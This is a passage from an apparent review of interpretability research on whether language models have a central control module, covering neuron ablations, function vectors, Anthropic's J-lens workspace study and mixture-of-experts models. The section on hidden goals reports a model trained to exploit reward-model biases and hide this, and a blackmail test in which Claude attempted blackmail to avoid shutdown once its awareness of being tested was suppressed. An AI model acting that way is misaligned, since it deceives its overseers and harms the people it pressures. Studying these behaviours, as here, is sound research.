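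The method could also have missed a controller. In the invented example above, the neuron that signals addition scores zero because it is equally active in both versions of the problem, although the model would stop adding without it. Any part that holds a goal common to both versions would also score close to zero. The main ablation has the same limitation, since it would replace this neuron's activity of 4.0 with 4.0, which changes nothing. This is an inference from the formula, and the researchers did not test it.

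The task descriptions in the supplement mostly support it. In the arithmetic tasks, the two versions differ in one number. Many of the physical and social prompts begin with the same two solved examples in both versions, so whatever the model learns about the task from them also stays the same.

The instruction does change in some tasks. In one, the model must sort numbers in either ascending or descending order. In three logic tasks, it must say which statement is right or which is wrong, and in a physical task, it must say which object is easier or harder to stack. Neurons that hold these instructions could score highly. But these changes only reverse a choice within one kind of problem, and no pair of prompts changes the task from, say, addition to translation.

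Some neurons ranked in the top 0.1% in two or more domains, and the researchers labelled these "Shared". They are the most obvious candidates for a broad role, but their activity must differ between the two versions of a problem, so they probably represent more than a constant goal. They might help to write answers of any kind, or respond to words that reverse a question. The reported ablations don't test them separately.

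Domains also share a larger proportion of neurons when less important ones are included. Expanding the lists from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5% raises the overlap between domains from 3.0% to 10.2%. At 5%, the overlap within domains is 14.1%, and random lists would overlap by about 2.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, disturbing the top 5% for one task reduced accuracy in other domains by an average of 16.6%. The models therefore use many of the same neurons across domains, though this doesn't show that any of them direct the rest of the model.

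Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, so they would miss any part of the model that had finished processing the instruction at an earlier token. They also studied only feed-forward neurons, but attention heads are at least as plausible a location for control because they can carry an instruction to the position where the model answers.

A better search would compare prompts that differ only in their goal, such as "Add 86 and 15" and "Subtract 15 from 86". If the same units had high scores for many unrelated changes of goal, they would be good candidates for a controller.

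### Localisers borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find a brain network by comparing activity in two conditions, a contrast called a localiser. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same localisers to language models in *The LLM Language Network*, which also reports the ablations that destroyed the models' ability to write coherent text. To find the language units, they compared activity for 240 sentences with activity for 240 strings of made-up words and selected the 1% of units whose activity was most clearly higher for sentences.

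This worked in all ten models in which they tested ablation. Localisers for two other human networks gave mixed results:

- For the multiple-demand network, they compared hard and easy arithmetic. In three of ten models, removing the selected units did more damage to difficult mathematical problems, as one would expect if the units supported demanding thought.
- For the theory-of-mind network, which people use to reason about what others believe, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the selected units had a specific effect in four of ten models.

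Comparing hard and easy problems might reveal units that respond to effort, which attribution patching could miss. The comparison would still miss a unit that represents the goal "do arithmetic" equally in both conditions.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the work on mathematical and social units with 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the selected units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On one set of mathematical problems, removing the least active units did the most harm.

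Removing the mathematical units also damaged social reasoning more than removing the social units did, on all three sets of stories. It is more likely that the localiser failed to isolate the units that matter for either ability than that it found a domain-general network. Such a network should also support mathematics, but removing these units had no special effect on mathematics.

Even the language result has a possible alternative explanation. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a few units in language models have activity up to 20 times as large as others in their layer. A localiser that looks for large differences in activity is likely to select these units, and setting them to zero could disrupt everything the model does. A comparison with random units doesn't rule this out, because a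 random sample would probably contain few of these outliers.

This might help explain why the two sets of language ablations had such different effects. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that their models could no longer do any task presented in words, whereas Han and colleagues' model still reasoned correctly, but with faulty grammar. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed units from the output of each layer, which all later layers use. Han and colleagues changed neurons inside the layers, which makes it easier to disturb one process without disturbing the others.

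Training can also push similar units together. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, gave the units of an existing model positions on a flat sheet and trained it further with an extra term:

total error = task error + α · spatial error

The spatial error is lower when neighbouring units respond alike, and α sets its importance. The sheet developed separate clusters for language, mathematical problems and reasoning about beliefs, although the last was only weakly selective. Clustering makes units easier to locate, but it is not evidence of a controller, because the "multiple-demand" cluster comes from comparing mathematical questions with questions about stories, which would also find units that only do mathematics. In the study's lesion experiments, which concerned vision, suppressing the units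 that responded most to faces nearly eliminated the model's ability to identify faces, but it could still identify bodies, scenes and objects.

### Less sharply divided circuits

Hanna and colleagues used a different method to look for a division between language and other abilities. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they found the circuit for each of ten tasks, the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. Half the tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and the other half required reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital.

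The circuits for different language tasks had a median overlap of only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between language tasks and the others. A single language module should have produced heavy overlap. However, a circuit for one language task performed other language tasks better than reasoning tasks, so the circuits seem to do related work with mostly different connections.

Han and colleagues found a clearer division, but they studied individual neurons in much larger models. Hanna and colleagues treated all the feed-forward neurons in a layer as one component, which could hide specialised groups within it. Their method could also miss a controller, as could Nikankin and colleagues' test of arithmetic circuits, because the rest of the model still supplies any signal that identifies the task.

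Other researchers grouped parts of language models into communities by the skills they support and found a more distributed organisation. The communities had distinct patterns of skills but relied heavily on interactions with one another, somewhat like regions in the brains of birds and small mammals. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning should use this distributed learning instead of changing one module at a time.

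### Attention heads that carry a task

Work on attention heads comes closer to finding something that selects a task. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it will probably write "small" without being told to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector.

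*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* describes how to find these heads:

1. Average each head's output over many prompts that show the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

If the model gives "small" a probability of 10% after the shuffling and 16% after the replacement, the head's score is 0.06. Unlike attribution patching with two addition problems, this method compares a prompt that defines the task with one that doesn't, so it can detect a signal for the task itself. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages the scores over 37 tasks.

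Adding up the average outputs of the best heads gives the function vector v. The researchers then add it to the residual stream h at one layer, at the last token of a prompt that contains no examples:

h ← h + v

With the vector for opposites, the prompt "big:" should lead to "small", and "wet:" should lead to "dry". The vector specifies the task and the prompt supplies the word, much as the goal input in the Stroop network favours colour naming without choosing a colour. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors also worked in ordinary text that looked nothing like the original examples. Some vectors could be added together to specify a more complex task.

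The function vector resembles the rule input in Driscoll and colleagues' network, except that the experimenter supplied the rule input, whereas the language model computes the function vector from examples. This is good evidence that language models form signals that can select a task, but weaker evidence for a central controller, because the heads may only pass on a result computed elsewhere in the model.

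Later work makes a single location look less likely. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes heads in Llama-3.1-8B that produce another kind of task representation. These heads are largely different from the 20 that contribute most to function vectors across tasks, so the model represents its task in at least two sets of heads.

The choice of heads also depends on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their output on a task differs from what would be expected from ordinary text. On one task, this method and Todd and colleagues' method each selected ten heads, but only two were the same. Both selections scored 0.40 when the vector was calculated in a suitable way. Several sets of heads may therefore each contain enough information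 to select a task, which would make it hard to remove that ability by removing one set.

Function vectors don't seem to stay active the way a goal does in the prefrontal cortex. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they are effective mostly at particular tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. The same researchers could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 models, so it is uncertain how general the method is.

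The function-vector heads partly meet the criteria of location, breadth and selection. They are a small part of the model and contribute to many tasks, but those tasks are all short and learned from examples in the prompt. To test for selective damage, researchers could remove the heads that contribute across tasks and check whether the model stops using the examples but still completes familiar phrases. If the heads are part of a general controller, removing them should also stop the model from following written instructions and goals implied in a conversation.

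## The shared workspace found in Claude models

Researchers at Anthropic found representations in Claude models that are used in a wider range of tasks than function vectors are, from silent arithmetic to planning a rhyme. They compare these representations to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience.

In 1988 Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all these processes. A person can then talk about it, reason with it and use it in whatever they are doing. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which the workspace consists of neurons with long fibres.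 These neurons are denser in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. The workspace therefore partly overlaps with the multiple-demand network, but in the theory it mainly makes information available rather than deciding what to do with it.

### How the Jacobian lens works

People can usually put conscious thoughts into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has four steps:

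1. Choose a layer, and work out how a tiny change in the residual stream at one token would change the stream in the last layer, at that token and at all later ones. The resulting grid of numbers is a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many tokens in 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text.
3. Multiply the stream by this average, then apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
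4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

As formulas, steps 2 and 3 are:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all t′ ≥ t

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the stream at the chosen layer, t and t′ are positions in the text, and W is the matrix that turns the final stream into scores. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

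Suppose the stream contains only two numbers and the later layers, on average, swap them. In the last layer, a large first number favours the word "web" and a large second number favours "spider". If a middle layer contains (3, 1), J turns this into (1, 3), so "spider" comes first. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and reads the middle layer as if it were the last, so it would put "web" first.

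The averaging is meant to remove the peculiarities of single prompts. In one prompt, a "spider" pattern might make the model more likely to say "eight", but across a thousand prompts its most consistent effect should be to make the model more likely to say "spider".

The method gives each token one direction in the stream, called its J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activity that can be produced by adding together only a few of the vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts.

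Researchers can use the same vectors to change what the model is processing. If the stream contains 4 units of "spider" and none of "ant", swapping the two leaves it with none of "spider", 4 units of "ant", and everything else unchanged.

### Reports and silent reasoning

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens, and the model said "Soccer". When they swapped the vectors for soccer and rugby, it said "Rugby".

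This result is not very surprising, since the vectors were chosen for their effect on what the model says. It is more surprising that the same vectors matter for words the model never says. The model has to identify the animal before it can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the J-lens at the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the answer that fits the alternative 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

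In longer calculations, the intermediate results appeared in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 highest, then 42 about eight layers later (counting the whole model as 100 layers), and 49 only in the last layers. The J-space can also contain plans. Sonnet 4.5 was about to end a line of verse with "the coming fight". After researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, it wrote "morning light", so the planned word had affected the word before it, as in the earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

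In the example closest to cognitive control, the model had to choose between A and B. It was told that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and was asked to consider whether to repeat or switch. The J-lens showed "repeat" or "switch", whichever was appropriate, and swapping the two reversed the model's choice. The J-space therefore contained a decision about what to do, rather than only a fact to use. But the test used only one pair of prompts, which named both strategies.

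### Comparing the J-space with the rest of a concept

A model's representation of rugby contains much more than the J-lens vector for rugby. To test whether the rest could serve the same function, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activity after prompts of the form "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted its average activity for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the variance.

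They then repeated the naming experiment with each part separately, after scaling all the changes to the same size. They did the same for the hidden step in two-step questions, where the J-space part held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. For the last column of the table, they also held the relevant J-space values fixed so that the remainder could not act by restoring the concept in the J-space.

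| Experiment | What counts as success | J-lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the chosen item | The new item is among the five likeliest answers | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | The matching answer is the likeliest | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

A small part of the representation therefore produces most of the effect in both experiments. Because of the scaling, the test compares equal amounts of change. Without scaling, the remainder of a concept vector is nearly four times as long as the J-space part (√(93.5 / 6.5) ≈ 3.8), so the comparison doesn't show how much each part contributes during normal use. In a related experiment, though, the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength.

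The 0% in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers held the J-space values fixed in every layer, and in the last layers the J-lens vector for "rugby" is almost the same as the direction that makes the model say "rugby". Fixing the value in those layers would make it hard for the model to give that answer, regardless of where the concept came from. The second row doesn't have this problem because the fixed values were for the hidden step, not the answer.

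### Instructions change what enters the J-space

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. "Orange" appeared in the J-lens when the model was partway through copying the word "crookedly". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Neither task was evident in the copied sentence.

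The target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. Telling the model to ignore the concept made it appear more often than giving no instruction, but less often than telling the model to think about it. People have the same difficulty when told not to think of a white bear.

A question can have this effect without naming a concept. When the model was asked to continue a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while it was reading the same passage. The model must have represented the grammar both times, so the question affected whether that information reached the J-space.

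### One concept in many tasks

A workspace should make the same information available to different processes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, this worked in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the change raised that to 101. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. The model may represent small numbers outside the J-space, or in directions that don't match the words for them.

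After a successful swap, the model still named a capital when the prompt asked for one. The swapped part of the J-space supplied the country, but something else, perhaps another part of the J-space, determined what the model did with it.

### What the model can do without the J-space

The model did some tasks without using the J-space, even when it contained relevant information. Researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

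An experiment on line lengths had a similar result. To break lines at a regular width, a model must track how many characters it has written. While it was doing this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model had to state the length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

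The researchers then suppressed the J-space as a whole, which is the closest any of the cases so far comes to a frontal lesion in a large language model. At every token and across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left alone the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those would simply have stopped it from saying what it was about to say. They used three strengths of suppression, which differed in how many layers they covered.

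| Task | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Almost none |
| Finding the odd one out | Almost none |
| Copying an answer out of a passage | Almost none |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Almost none |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Almost none |
| Two-step questions | From near-perfect to near zero at the highest strength |
| Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, answering trivia questions | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
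| Summarising, translating, writing a sonnet | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| School mathematics problems | Much smaller loss if the model wrote out its steps |

Most next-token predictions in ordinary text changed much less than the answers to two-step questions did. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

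Suppression may have damaged some tasks and spared others partly because of the form of the answer. In all five spared tasks, the model picks from a few options or copies from the text in front of it, while most of the damaged tasks require it to produce its own words. Trivia questions needn't involve more reasoning than multiple-choice questions about knowledge, yet suppression damaged only the trivia questions. Removing vectors that promote words could make it harder for the model to find the right words, even if its reasoning survived. Testing two-step questions with multiple-choice answers would help separate this explanation from a loss of reasoning.

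The mathematics finding supports the idea that the J-space stores intermediate results, because a model that can write a result down and read it again has less need to keep it there.

The errors also look more like the loss of a store than the loss of a controller. A model without its controller should give good answers to the wrong question. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples from ordinary text, the model instead continued fluently but replaced a specific prediction with a generic one. For instance, it no longer took account of a botanist's nationality when completing the name of a plant species.

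### Avoiding an obvious answer

A smaller experiment, which Dehaene and Naccache describe, looks more like a test of cognitive control. The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it. One passage, for example, implied France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model was then told either to name the country or to name a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" vector from the early part of the workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked, but when told to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. Removing the vector from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

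Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the role of the prefrontal cortex in suppressing a strong response. The experiment is a good example of selective damage, but the researchers removed the concept the model had to avoid, not the instruction to avoid it. An intact controller would also fail without information about which answer to reject. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of control uses the J-space, but not whether the J-space does the controlling.

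They also report preliminary results on sequences of words in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Suppressing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent.

### Layers, capacity and connections

The J-space seems to act as a workspace only in some layers. With layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100, J-lens readouts are mostly noise until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they contain ideas that persist from one token to the next. In the last layers, they mostly show the next word.

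At any token in the workspace layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the stream. These vectors often overlap in meaning, so they represent fewer separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-lens at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, dozens of animals appeared, including some the model had not read yet. When a colour followed a run of animals, colours immediately replaced most of the animals.

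The J-space also has unusually strong connections to the rest of the model. In the workspace layers, the next layer's feed-forward neurons amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of attention heads in these layers that most faithfully copy J-lens vectors from one token to another. They then compared switching off these "broadcast heads" with switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers.

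| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, in the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Tokens where the model's likeliest next word changed | 5% | 2% |

In a separate test, the researchers injected a concept into the J-space and asked the model what it noticed. Switching off the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. This is a more conventional ablation than suppressing the J-space, because the heads are fixed parts of the model. The result shows that the broadcast heads matter for passing J-space contents along, as expected of a relay.

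### How post-training changed the contents

The workspace was already present in the base model. Post-training mainly changed whose reactions it contained. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading this, the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At the same point in the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels".

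Post-training also added what may be a form of self-monitoring. The researchers told both models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, and both usually failed. "Damn" appeared in the post-trained model's J-lens in 82% of trials and in the base model's in 30%. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% and 17%. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself, and not the failure, might have caused these words to appear. (Developers can also train a model in ways intended to change what its workspace contains.)

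Pretraining was enough to produce the workspace, and post-training can add a point of view to it later. The workspace therefore does not depend on the model having a fixed character or goals.

### Looking for hidden goals

A workspace, like a central control module, might reveal a model's goals. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens at the start of its responses, even when the question was a simple sum. Neither word appeared in a model without this training.

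In another test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 trials, and its J-lens readout included the words "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the vectors for these and related words, it attempted blackmail 13 times. This suggests that recognising the scenario as a test had contributed to its good behaviour.

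The J-lens could still miss a harmful goal, because a behaviour that has become automatic might not use the J-space, just as inserting line breaks doesn't. The researchers therefore do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to detect harmful goals.

### What the researchers leave open

The J-lens shows only concepts named by a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. Some lists make no sense to people, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise.

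The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, and the boundary between intermediate ideas and upcoming words is partly a matter of judgement. The early layers may appear to lack a workspace only because the lens fails to detect it there. The researchers also don't know when in pretraining the J-space develops or how it depends on a model's size. They have not identified the mechanism that puts a concept into the J-space, which is the most important gap for the question of control.

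### What the invited experts accept and doubt

Dehaene and Naccache accept most of the comparison with their theory and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They find it especially interesting that the workspace developed through training, without anyone designing it. But they also describe several differences from the brain:

- Their theory predicts neurons dedicated to the workspace, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing.
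- Loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace. A transformer has no such loops, although its successive layers and the text it writes may partly make up for this.
- The model has no body, and a conversation doesn't leave it with lasting memories.

Dehaene and Naccache also wanted better evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. In response, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for two countries. In early layers, the model's activity reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it usually matched one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this evidence for ignition, but think a full demonstration is still missing.

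Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) contains three commentaries. In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest is that the stream connects separate modules, as in global workspace theory, but the experiments did not show that such modules exist.

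This distinction also matters for control. If arithmetic and creative writing each had their own accessible representations, and the two sets had little influence on each other, the J-lens could still list them together. They would then look like one workspace because the same method had found both.

The commentators disagree about what the results imply about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness is nothing more than this kind of access, while Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether a model with such access has any experiences.

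### A partial replication on an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, tested the method with two collaborators on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. They used only 25 prompts to calculate the lens. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results varied:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
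| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Separate bands of layers | Present, but less clear |
| Hidden steps in multilingual tasks | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the hidden step worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Not replicated |

The two-step result is ambiguous because, if "France" and "Paris" have similar representations, swapping "France" for another country may change the answer directly. In Claude, swapping the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions for Qwen were too easy, and that the failures with rhymes and arithmetic may be due to experimental mistakes or a less capable model.

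His team also found that when Qwen read an ambiguous line, Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the J-lens shortly before words such as "song" or "poem". The original study had not reported this. Each of these phrases is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary. Preliminary tests suggest that the phrases help the model work out what kind of text it is reading. If so, the J-space may sometimes contain a question the model has yet to resolve, which is closer to a goal than a fact such as "France" is.

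Nanda is less convinced by the blackmail experiment. Removing the vectors for "fake" and "fictional" may have made it harder for the model to write those words, and what it writes affects what it does next. Anthropic has released code for the method and a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can check such results.

### Does the method favour words?

The J-lens can only find directions associated with tokens, and it selects them for their influence on the model's output. It would therefore list only words even if the workspace also contained images, plans or relationships that no single word describes. Butlin and colleagues add that we should expect a method that looks for influential directions to find ones with widespread effects inside the model.

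Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In the two-step questions, the researchers identified the hidden concept without the J-lens, and its J-space part still had most of the effect. The broadcast heads also copied J-lens vectors much better than any heads copied a rotated set of vectors with the same geometry. Neither result rules out a larger workspace in which the J-space is only the word-like part. Gurnee and colleagues also found some other directions that later neurons amplified more strongly than J-lens vectors.

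There are also reasons why a language model's workspace might really consist largely of words. The model can act only by producing tokens, so representations already close to tokens are convenient. Nanda suggests that the many parts of a model need to use the same direction for each concept, and that training may gradually make this the direction that leads the model to say it.

### A medium that a controller could use

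The J-space partly meets the location criterion. Researchers can identify the directions and layers it occupies, but it has no units of its own. The broadcast heads are easier to locate, though they seem to transmit its contents without determining them.

The shared workspace largely meets the breadth criterion, since it contributes to factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes, translation and choices. It also largely meets the selective damage criterion, although the spared tasks mostly had simpler answers. A shared store would meet both criteria as easily as a controller would.

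The evidence for selection is much weaker. In most experiments, the J-space supplied information and the prompt determined what to do with it. The exception is the swap of "repeat" and "switch", which shows that the J-space can contain something that selects an action. A more general test would keep the information the same and change only the operation, for example by swapping "capital" for "currency" in a question about France, or "translate" for "add" in an instruction. If the model reliably changed tasks, the J-space would contain its current goal as well as the information it is using.

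Current evidence suggests that the J-space is better described as a medium than as a controller. The distinction is not absolute, because in global workspace theory the current contents help determine what enters next. A series of such steps could direct a model's behaviour without a separate part in charge. The sequence 21, 42, 49 fits this description, but the prompt had already specified each step of that calculation.

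If the model has a separate controller, it may be whatever determines the contents of the J-space. Something brings the length of a line into the J-space when the user asks for it, and keeps it out when the model only has to break the line. This could be one general mechanism that serves every task, or many attention heads that each respond to particular wording, such as "how many", and fetch the matching information. The heads that carry function vectors are worth testing, since Gurnee and colleagues note that they lie at similar depths to the broadcast heads. Researchers could switch them off and check whether the J-space still changes with the question. If one small set of heads controlled what enters the J-space for line lengths, grammar and arithmetic alike, it would be a much better candidate for a central control module than the J-space itself.

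## Training and architecture choices that shape specialisation

Language models developed specialised neurons and a shared workspace without being designed to. Developers can also shape this structure on purpose by changing a network's layout, controlling which examples change which weights, or adding a penalty to the training error. Most people who use these methods want models that are easier to understand, or dangerous knowledge that is easier to remove. The methods were not meant to prevent a central control module, so we have to infer their effect on control from the results.

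### A model with four assigned experts

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built language models with parts that correspond to four human brain networks. They started with existing models of about a billion parameters and made four copies of every layer. The copies, called experts, were meant for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. In each layer, a small router sends each token to one of the four. Training had three stages:

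1. The researchers collected 3,055 worked answers to problems and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assign each sentence to an expert. Each expert learned to predict the text assigned to it.
2. They froze the experts and trained the routers on the same answers.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general instructions and answers, without any labels.

The experts kept their specialities through the third stage, even though that stage made up most of the training and nothing in it enforced them. The routers still sent most tokens in mathematical problems to the logic expert. Removing that expert substantially lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert raised them slightly.

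To test whether the specialities helped, the researchers also trained a version with the sentences randomly assigned to experts. The table shows average scores on a set of reasoning tests.

| Version | Based on OLMo-2-1B | Based on Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Experts with random sentences | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| Specialised experts | 38.7 | 36.3 |
| Specialised, without the least relevant expert | 39.2 | 37.4 |
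| Specialised, two experts per token | 39.7 | 35.4 |

Specialisation did not lower average performance, but the gains are small and uneven. On one set of school mathematics problems, the specialised Llama model scored 34.7% and the ordinary one 35.7%. In the fourth row, the researchers chose by intuition which expert to remove. The specialised model also needs more memory because it stores four copies of each layer, even though each token passes through only one. The 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* adds models with 3 billion parameters and claims only that the method matches or outperforms comparable models.

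The design still needs something to choose between the experts. The researchers modelled the logic expert on the multiple-demand network, but it is one of four equal experts and has no influence over the other three. The routers choose between them. They are easy to locate and handle every kind of text, so they partly meet three of the four criteria for a control module. The test of selective damage would be to scramble the routers and leave the experts intact, but the researchers did not report doing this.

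It is also unclear whether the routers respond to the user's goal or only to the subject of the text. They were trained on sentences that GPT-4o had sorted by the kind of thinking involved, so a sentence full of numbers might go to the logic expert whatever the user wants. A router could in principle use the instruction, because attention heads may already have copied it into the token's residual stream. Researchers could test this by putting "Ann bought 12 apples and 7 pears" after a request to add and after a request to translate, then comparing which experts receive the sentence's tokens.

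Removing the language expert had the broadest effect, lowering scores on almost every test, usually to the level of guessing. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the early layers send most tokens to this expert, so without it the later experts receive little useful input. Nearly every task depends on the language expert, but there is no sign that it controls what the other experts do.

### Super experts

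Many large language models already contain experts that nobody assigned to a subject. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many small feed-forward networks instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If h is the token's stream after rescaling, the router calculates a weight for every expert and the layer adds up the outputs of the top k:

g = softmax(h · W)

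output = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(h), over the k experts with the highest gᵢ

If four experts receive weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2, the layer's output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The other two experts do not run. Skipping them saves computing power, which is the main reason developers use the design. Ordinary training produces both the routers and the experts' weights.

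Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts in these models matter far more than the rest. They switched off three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten of the 15,677 in DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of randomly chosen experts.

| Model | Test | Intact | Super experts off | Random experts off |
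|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, answering directly | Everyday physics, multiple choice | 79.3% | 72.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3, answering directly | School mathematics | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3, reasoning at length | Harder mathematics | 88.0% | 1.4% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harder mathematics | 97.6% | 4.0% | 98.0% |

Judged by these scores alone, the parts that Su and colleagues found could look like a prefrontal cortex. They are few, sit in a known place and serve many tasks, and removing them ruins demanding reasoning but harms performance on simple questions much less. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 still predicted ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose only from 3.3 to 5.2.

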